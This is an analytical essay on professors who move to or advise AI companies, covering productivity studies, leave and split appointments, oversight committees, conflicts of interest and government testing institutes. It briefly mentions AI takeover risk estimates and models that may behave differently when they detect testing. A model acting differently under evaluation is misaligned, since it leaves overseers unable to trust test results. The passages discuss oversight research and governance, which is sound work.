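The percentage gap was larger for patents, but both groups patented rarely. The future leavers averaged about one university patent every 15 years, 206 percent more than their peers, who averaged about one every 47. Only 24 of the leavers had enough patents to compare before and after, so the study cannot show whether moving changed how much they patented.

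How productive founders look also depends on which peers they are compared with. Robert Lowe and Claudia Gonzalez-Brambila, whose results Toole and Czarnitzki summarize, studied 150 professors who had started companies. The biomedical founders published more than people from their own graduate schools but less than their coauthors at the same university. A founder's coauthors are probably a closer match in talent and subject, but their output may also depend on the founder's, so this comparison is imperfect too.

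### Patents and wartime contracts

In 2009, Pierre Azoulay, Ding and Stuart examined whether patenting harms the research of scientists who remain in universities. They followed 3,862 academic life scientists and found that patenting raised the number of papers the scientists published. Patenting may also have shifted their research toward questions of commercial interest.

They used weighting to correct for selection. Prolific scientists are more likely to patent, so the analysis gives less weight to prolific scientists who patent and more to those who do not. This makes patenters and non-patenters similar in their recorded histories, but it cannot correct for unrecorded plans. Patenting is a much smaller step than taking a company job, since the professor keeps the same laboratory, students and employer. The result suggests that an interest in commerce need not reduce publishing, but it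 is weak evidence about the effects of leave.

In work published in 2023, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used the contracts of OSRD, the wartime research agency, to trace the inventions the agency paid for. They compared places and technologies that had received much of this work with others, before and after the war. The places with more wartime research became centers of invention, and the effect lasted into the 1970s.

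This is the best statistical evidence that wartime research had lasting effects, but it covers places rather than individual researchers. OSRD also preferred laboratories that were already capable, and comparing changes over time removes only part of that advantage. A county could prosper because professors came home with new skills, because companies kept their wartime staff or because the government kept buying. The data cannot show how much a department gained when a physicist returned after two years away.

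### AI professors and their students' companies

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities wholly or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the professors, more than any other employer.

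To build the list, they searched LinkedIn for AI professors and for people who had reviewed papers for the main AI conferences, and read 4,086 profiles. At the four universities they checked, their sample covered an average of 71 percent of the AI professors, so the true number of departures was probably higher. Founders were also hard to count. *The AI brain drain* (Gofman 2021), an article on an earlier draft, gave the same total of 211 but put the number who had started companies at close to 90.

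Gofman and Jin studied whether students at universities that AI professors had left went on to found AI companies. They did not measure what the professors published after leaving. The sample included 504 founders who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. For each university, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left and compared years with many departures to years with few, adjusting for permanent differences between universities and for trends common to all of them.

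Departures of tenured professors mattered when they happened four to six years before a student graduated. A typical increase in these departures (one standard deviation) went with about 5 percent fewer future founders. Those who did found companies raised about 20 percent ($1.66 million) less early funding. Most of these students started their degrees after the professors left, so they never had the chance to learn from them.

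The selection problem in this study is that a university already in decline may lose both professors and ambitious students, making the professors' departures look like the cause of the decline. Gofman and Jin tested for this and found no effect of departures on whether graduates founded other kinds of information technology companies. Departures also did not reduce the number of new doctoral students who won prestigious AI fellowships. These checks make a general decline unlikely, but they do not rule out a decline confined to AI that good fellowship students failed to notice.

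Gofman's 2021 article bears on leave because it compares partial departures with complete ones. Of the 211 professors, 141 left completely and 70 kept a university affiliation. Students did worse after partial departures than after complete ones. Gofman's explanation was that a professor who holds both positions teaches less and also blocks the hiring of a replacement. He found no measurable harm where a university replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing.

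Harvard's government department had the same worry about Kissinger's vacant professorship. But Gofman also noted that the most prominent professors were the most likely to keep an affiliation, so their students may have suffered more simply because they had lost a better teacher. He was describing follow-up work on a draft, and his article does not give the size of the difference.

### AI researchers in employment records

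Most studies of scientists' moves rely on the affiliations printed on their papers, so they miss researchers who join a company and stop publishing. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to the US Census Bureau's records of jobs and earnings, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 whether or not they published. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

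The study compares researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers who moved between universities, rather than with those who stayed. Both groups were willing to change jobs, which people who never move may not be. The analysis covers moves between 2004 and 2018 and matches people by field, age and year of the move. It leaves out the year just before each move, when someone looking for a job may be working less than usual.

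Three years after the move, the researchers in industry were publishing 64 percent fewer papers and receiving 530 percent more patents than the comparison would predict. Before moving, they published 2.09 papers and received 0.06 patents a year, so the estimates amount to a loss of about 1.3 papers a year and a gain of about a third of a patent. The estimated loss of papers is fairly precise, with a margin of error from about 57 to 71 percent, but the increase in patents could be anywhere from roughly twofold to eighteenfold.

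How far this solves the selection problem depends on the comparison group. That group was already publishing 3.39 papers a year, so the AI researchers who went to industry started out behind it, unlike the life scientists in Toole and Czarnitzki's study. Akcigit and colleagues checked whether the two groups had been drifting apart in the years before the move and found no sign of it, which is reassuring about the researchers who were heading for 7 papers a year. But the check cannot rule out that some researchers had already decided to build products instead of writing papers and chose industry for that reason. Their move would then be a result of the decision to publish less.

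Under either explanation, universities and other scientists see fewer public papers from the people who left. But which explanation is correct affects what a university could achieve by persuading them to stay.

Most of the movers were also not senior professors. In 2021, 6.6 percent of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1 percent of older ones. The employment records identify the type of employer but not the person's rank, so the academics in the study include some doctoral students and adjunct teachers. A tenured professor with an established group may react differently to a company job than a postdoctoral researcher who needs one. The last moves in the analysis took place in 2018, before Anthropic existed, and companies' rules on publishing may have changed since. Akcigit and colleagues circulated the study as a National Bureau of Economic Research working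 paper, without peer review.

Academics who moved to industry also earned 63 percent more than the comparison predicted. Los Alamos had tried to keep money out of the decision by paying professors in proportion to their old salaries. An AI researcher who wants to return to a university today may have to take a large pay cut, which makes a right to return less effective as protection.

### Permanent moves and leaves with a return

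Professors who leave for a year or two and then come back are nearly invisible in all this. Each dataset handles them differently.

Toole and Czarnitzki found that about a third of the scientists who moved to companies had left academic research for a time and a third had left permanently. They could not trace the rest. They nevertheless counted every year after a scientist's first company grant as "after the move", including years when the scientist may have been back at a university. The drop of 16.7 percent is therefore an average over people still at companies, people who had returned and people who had perhaps never fully left. Part-time work was common among founders of this period. Toole and Czarnitzki cite a study by David Audretsch and Paula Stephan, which found that 70 percent of 50 academics who founded biotechnology companies worked for the company only part-time.

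Gofman and Jin date a professor's departure from the first day of a company affiliation. They acknowledge that this date is imprecise because some professors go on leave before they officially resign, and they average departures over several years to reduce the problem. But they have no separate category for professors on leave or for those who came back.

The census study excludes short leaves. A researcher counts as having moved to industry only if their main job was at a university for the four years before the move and outside universities for the four years from the move onward. Akcigit and colleagues mention the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business. She returned to Stanford in less than two years, so the estimate of lost papers would exclude her. It would also exclude anyone who kept to Harvard's two-year limit.

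The rules make sense for a study of permanent moves, because including people who came back would blur the result, but they mean that the 64 percent loss should not be applied to a professor on leave. In the same records, about 70 percent of the researchers who moved were still in industry within five years, so up to 30 percent were not. Some of these had presumably gone back to universities, which suggests that returning is fairly common, but the study does not report what they published there.

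Between 2001 and 2016, 9.9 percent of AI researchers whose main job was at a university also held a job outside the university sector. From 2017 to 2021 the share was 11.5 percent, while the rate for scientists in general barely changed. The records cover only employees, so these figures leave out consultants whom companies pay as independent contractors. The best data on AI researchers therefore largely omit the kind of work that Harvard's 20 percent limit on outside work was designed for.

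Nobody has measured the benefit that universities hope for when they grant leave. Doing so would require comparing professors' publication records before, during and after leave with those of similar professors who did not go. Researchers would also have to take care in interpreting the first years back, when a professor may publish work that the company had held up, or may publish little while starting new projects and recruiting students. Counting papers would still miss much of what a professor could bring back, such as a better idea of which problems matter, or a student who learned to run large experiments.

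Publication records don't measure independence or loyalty either. If a professor drops a paper because the company objects, the record looks the same as if the experiment had failed. Nor do the records show when a professor stands aside from a hiring committee.

University records, which none of these studies uses, contain some of the missing information. They include who asked for leave, who was refused, who was approved but stayed, and who returned or resigned when the leave ended. Professors who applied for leave but did not take it would make a better comparison group than colleagues who never considered it, although a university may refuse leave for reasons that also affect research, such as a heavy teaching load.

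## Recent reports: professors in safety roles at AI companies

Few of the professors who joined AI companies in the last three years have had time to return to their universities, so career data cannot yet show what happens to them. The evidence so far comes from university announcements, interviews and newspaper reports, which usually include the job title but not the contract terms.

In July 2026 The Atlantic identified more than 80 current and former professors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, and observers thought the real number was higher. Anthropic alone had recently hired an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland, a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin and the head of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department. The count covers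 every kind of work and includes both people on leave and people who resigned, so it doesn't show how many professors do safety work or how many can return to their universities. The only evidence on those questions comes from individual cases, most of them involving well-known professors.

### Leave, and how it ends

Duffy's *Hyped Just About Right* reports that Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, went on leave in the spring of 2024 to work at OpenAI. He works there on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Harvard's two-year limit on leave would have forced him to choose between the two jobs by early 2026 at the latest, but in the fall of 2025 Harvard gave him a split appointment.

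Douglas Finkbeiner, a Harvard astronomer and physicist, spent a year working with Anthropic and then returned to Harvard, as a leave is supposed to allow. In October 2026 the dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences named him her senior adviser on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He brings experience inside an AI company, but also recent ties to one of Harvard's suppliers, since the faculty provides its members with Claude, Anthropic's model. If he kept any stake in Anthropic, he would need to recuse himself whenever Harvard chooses between Claude and a rival.

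Ben Levinstein, who works on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, was an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced in March that he had been on leave at Anthropic and would leave Illinois in the fall to continue there. The notice does not specify whether his work at Anthropic concerns safety.

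Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who join AI labs on leave to follow Levinstein's path and stay in industry, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Gonzalez would like professors to bring industry experience back to the classroom, but said it would be very hard to give up a company's computers and return to students with little equipment. This is one professor's guess, but it fits the census records, in which most AI researchers who moved to industry stayed there. Those records leave out short leaves.

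Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, changed his mind much sooner. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, and minutes later he announced that he would join OpenAI's safety division. BetaKit reported that he was leaving the university, but *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) listed him among professors on leave. Tiku was probably right, because *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) still called him a Toronto professor in September.

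Instead of taking the OpenAI job, Tsimerman founded the nonprofit Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. The institute started with $10 million from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, and Tsimerman is its scientific director. It is unclear whether he ever started work at OpenAI, or why he changed course. His Toronto post must have made the change less risky, but a new Fields medalist, unlike an ordinary mathematician, can find backers in weeks.

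Aleksander Madry's chair at MIT secured his income but gave him no claim to his safety job at OpenAI. Madry, a computer scientist, took leave from MIT to join the company and led its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a project on AI reasoning and put other managers in charge of the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the new project important, so the move may have had nothing to do with a disagreement over safety.

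### Harvard's split appointment

Harvard created the Catalyst Professorship in 2024 so that senior professors could take industry jobs without giving up teaching. Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026) names its first three holders. Doug Melton, a stem cell scientist, is a research fellow at Vertex Pharmaceuticals. Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician, leads a science team at Google Research, and Barak is on OpenAI's technical staff.

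Only Barak has a safety role. He values the post partly because he can use what he learns there to teach AI safety to Harvard students. This brings knowledge back to the university directly and while he is still learning, whereas a professor on leave would have to wait a year or two to teach it.

The earlier cases show two problems with this arrangement. One is harm to students, who in Gofman's study did worse after professors' partial departures than after complete ones. The other is confusion over who owns an idea. Philip Anderson could divide his time between Bell Labs and Princeton fairly easily because he published much the same physics from both. Barak's two jobs also overlap, but OpenAI keeps many of its methods secret, and Harvard did not explain in its announcement who owns an idea he has while advising a student on a problem that OpenAI also works on. Harvard has at least made his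 second employer public, whereas students at Columbia in 1957 may not have known that Charles Townes was consulting for Bell.

Harvard offers the post only to professors "of the highest academic distinction", so it does little for junior researchers. Elsewhere, such arrangements may be getting rarer. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, many corporate labs let established academics keep part-time university posts. One New York University professor thought the companies' competition for talent had since made these posts rarer, but other professors saw no difference.

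It's hard to judge from public remarks how independent a professor is when they also work for a company. In the Harvard Gazette interview *I don't know if this is going to turn out well* (October 2026), Brenner, who also works at Google, described spending five days checking an AI-assisted proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He was not quite convinced that the proof was correct, and thought the world had been much too quick to accept it. One hopes a professor will check claims this way, but the proof came from OpenAI, and a Google scientist risks very little by doubting a competitor's result.

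### Oversight from a university post

Zico Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024. He keeps his university job, so he needs no leave. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee has four members and can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. Kolter said it can also ask for a delay until the company takes certain precautions.

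In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a condition of letting OpenAI restructure itself to raise money more easily. Under the California agreement, Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. He does not sit on the company's own board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Altman had left the safety committee in 2024. The three members besides Kolter also sat on an OpenAI board. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a sharp critic of the company, said much depended on whether the committee could hire staff.

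Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has blocked dangerous models or approved every release.

At least one member has spoken very freely about the risks. Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and is not a professor, sits on the committee and on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, introduces three public lectures in which Christiano argued that the world should probably slow AI development now. He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. It probably helps that his main job, like Kolter's, is outside OpenAI. But he also still advises the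 US government's AI agency, which tests OpenAI's models and where he was head of safety until 2026.

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, has a similar seat at Anthropic. In October 2026 he joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on the risks of AI. Anthropic designed the trust for members with no financial stake in the company. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard's dean had announced that Stubbs was stepping down as her senior adviser on generative AI, the post that Finkbeiner then took. As adviser, he had helped faculty get access to Claude and other leading models.

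The Harvard Crimson reports no wrongdoing, and Stubbs referred its questions to Anthropic. A professor who leaves NSF must wait a year before dealing with its officials about a grant, whereas Stubbs went from helping to choose Harvard's AI suppliers to overseeing one of them in under a month. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. He can step aside when it discusses Anthropic, but much of what such a committee decides also affects Anthropic's competitors.

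Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar sat on Anthropic's trust from January to August 2026 and then became the company's first global affairs officer. An overseer who may later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Since 2019, Cuéllar has also been a member of the Harvard Corporation, the board that sets the limit on professors' leaves.

### Government institutes

Some professors work with government organizations that test AI models. Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, both of Oxford, have served as research directors at the UK's AI Security Institute while keeping their university posts. It isn't clear whether the government reimbursed Oxford for their time, as NSF reimburses American universities. Other US federal agencies can use the same law that NSF uses to borrow professors, so the institute's US counterpart could borrow them on the same terms.

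Canada's institute funds professors who remain at their universities. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the institute's research program funded four Canadian projects, each worth up to $165,000 a year, within an international program led by the UK. Such a grant raises few questions of loyalty because no company is involved, but it also doesn't give the professor access to an unreleased model.

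### The terms side by side

The table compares the current arrangements with the four precedents. "Not reported" marks a term missing from the announcements and press accounts.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who owns results | Who approves publication | Recusal | What guarantees return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos staff, 1943–45 | The government, through the University of California | The laboratory, from the wartime job | The government | Government reviewers | No rule recorded | Leave from the home university, for many senior staff |
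| Bell Labs summer consultants | The university, plus Bell's fee | Bell, from the consultancy only | Bell, for the laser patent | Bell | No rule recorded | Not needed |
| Professors on loan to NSF | The university, which NSF mostly repays | NSF can end the loan, not the job | Seldom arises | Seldom arises | Proposals from their own university and recent co-authors | The university still employs them |
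| Biotechnology founders | The university or the company, plus shares | Each employer, from its own post | Often the university, with a license to the company | Each for its own laboratory | No rule recorded | Boyer kept his post; Gilbert had no guarantee |
| Leave at an AI company (Madry; Barak in 2024) | The company, possibly with stock | The company, from the company job only | Not reported | The company | Not reported | The university, until the leave runs out |
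| Split appointment (Barak since 2025) | Each employer, for its share | Each employer, from its own post | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not needed |
| Oversight from a university post (Kolter, Stubbs) | The university; any fee not reported | Not reported | Seldom arises | Committee proceedings are confidential (Kolter) | Not reported | Not needed |

Most of the gaps are in the columns on ownership and recusal, so the table doesn't show whether Harvard or OpenAI has first claim on Barak's ideas, or which Harvard decisions Stubbs now stays out of. The parties may well have agreed on these terms in private. Historians learned such details about Los Alamos and Genentech only later, from archives and lawsuits.

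### Where the analogies hold

Professors have the most bargaining power before they accept a job. In 1943 a few physicists kept Los Alamos civilian by threatening not to join, and Robert Bacher wrote his resignation in advance. AI companies want well-known professors at least as badly as Los Alamos wanted physicists, partly because, according to Tiku, the professors keep some of the authority of an outside expert. A company that hires professors for their reputation has something to lose when one resigns publicly.

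The job market also protects these professors, much as it protected wartime physicists. Felix Bloch could leave Los Alamos to work on radar, and a safety researcher who falls out with one AI company can go to a rival, a nonprofit or a university. These options help established people most. A doctoral student who joined the same team has no professorship to return to, and is in a somewhat similar position to the young men at Los Alamos who would have faced the draft if they had left.

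Bell's example applies more narrowly to AI companies, which still publish fairly freely in only a few areas, including safety research. According to De Agostini, the papers they release tend to be about safety rather than what their most advanced models can do. A professor who finds a better way to detect deception in a model may therefore get to publish it, since the company loses little if a competitor's model also becomes safer. AT&T had a similar reason to let Walter Kohn publish his work on silicon.

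### Where they fail

Recusal works only if someone disinterested can take over. At NSF, a chemist who receives a proposal from her own university can pass it to another program officer who has no stake in it. But Madry's team assessed OpenAI's models for OpenAI, so if he had stood aside, his replacement would also have been an OpenAI employee with the same interest in the company's success.

OpenAI gives the final word on releases to a committee whose chairman, Kolter, works elsewhere. Formally, he has more power than any professor in the precedents had over how others used their work. He can stop a release, whereas James Franck got a hearing in Washington in 1945 and the government then ignored his advice. But Calvin told O'Brien that the commitments might prove to be just "words on paper", and Calvin had no way to check because the committee's proceedings are secret.

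Pay is an important difference between Los Alamos and AI companies. Los Alamos paid professors what they had earned before, so one who quit went home to the same standard of living. AI companies pay more than universities do and may add stock options, and stock affects a professor's decision to leave as well as her judgment of risk. Suppose a company grants a professor stock worth $4 million that becomes hers in equal parts over four years, a common schedule in the technology industry. If she goes home when her two-year leave ends, she gives up $2 million. If she resigns in protest after one year, she gives up $3 million. Even though the university has kept her post open, she may feel that she can't afford to return. AI companies' offers to professors on leave are not public and may be less generous.

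Owning stock also complicates decisions about safety. Herbert Boyer's shares in Genentech made it hard for him to be neutral about research that affected their price, but the Food and Drug Administration decided whether the company's drugs were safe to sell. AI companies decide for themselves whether their models are safe to release, sometimes on the advice of people who own part of the company.

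Secrecy at an AI company may also last longer than it did at Los Alamos or in biotechnology. The Los Alamos staff worked under much stricter rules, including censored mail and the Espionage Act, but when the war ended, the government began to release some of their reports under a guide that professors had helped write. Biotechnology companies had to publish an invention to patent it. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never has to publish it, and no outside body tells it when to release the method. An AI company also has a continuing reason for secrecy, because competition does not end as the war did and its next model may still use last year's method.

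There is some evidence that companies do hold work back. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He compared the companies to Exxon, which he said would never let its staff write freely about climate change. He would not name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. But he chairs a political committee funded by Anthropic and employees of other AI companies, so he had little reason to embarrass the industry.

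His account is about policy papers. A safety professor's most sensitive result would be that the employer's own model is dangerous, and a company seems unlikely to release that more readily than an essay on jobs.

### The case for going inside

The best argument for joining a company is that much of the work can't be done anywhere else. In 2024 Harvard's Kempner Institute, backed by a $500 million gift, was installing almost 400 of the advanced chips used to train AI, one of the largest clusters at any university. Meta had announced that it would buy 350,000 of the same chips, nearly 900 times as many. Some safety questions need little computing power, but a professor who wants to know whether the largest models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested needs access to those models.

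Government testers get access only on the company's terms. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The public had only OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards worked. The companies also did not have to follow the testers' advice. An employee on the safety team could presumably have run the tests, and Kolter's committee could have delayed the release.

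Professors inside AI companies can also push for openness. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who studies AI's effect on workers, told Tiku she was confident that the economists whom Google and Anthropic had hired would press for the release of more data. Lawmakers may also listen to these professors more. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who works on AI policy, heard from a friend on Capitol Hill that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. If this second-hand report is true, professors who want to influence regulation have a reason to take a company job, at least for a while.

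Casper drew the opposite conclusion and said he would never work for a big technology company. He thinks the job offers influence even researchers who haven't accepted one. He said most of the researchers on his old floor at MIT were thinking about a possible future at Anthropic, which could narrow what they study and recommend. The option of taking leave strengthens this effect, because a professor who might join a company next year has a reason to be tactful about it now. No survey has measured the effect. Casper accepts that AI money is hard to avoid and said he would take it through a third party.

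Kinder's own reservation was that few people both understand the technology and have the public's trust, and if those few can't speak freely after they join a company, everyone else loses them. Kevin Frazier and others who declined such jobs share the worry. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier 2026) warns that society could lose the expertise to govern what the companies build. The line between company staff and independent experts has also blurred. In July 2026 Chad Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, was named to a Federal Reserve task force on AI as an independent expert, a description that came from Anthropic.

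Access may also be worth less than outsiders assume. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, had argued for sharing data on how people use ChatGPT. She then had to explain to policymakers that such data would not tell them whether a worker was about to lose a job to an AI agent, and that they would learn more from watching an employer redesign its work. The important evidence for labor economics is therefore often outside the AI companies. Her point applies less to Madry or Barak, because the important evidence for safety is more often inside the companies, in training runs and unreleased models.

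Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit to promote independent safety audits of frontier models. If auditors had a legal right to see the models, professors would have much less need to join the companies in order to check them. Without that right, auditors would face the same obstacle as the UK institute.

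In July, Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to work on AI safety was inside a machine learning lab. But two months later he was hiring mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists for his own institute. Theoretical work suits an institute outside a lab, since a proof about how AI systems behave does not always require a particular company's model. But he has also announced that the institute will work with OpenAI and other labs, and those labs will decide how much to show it.
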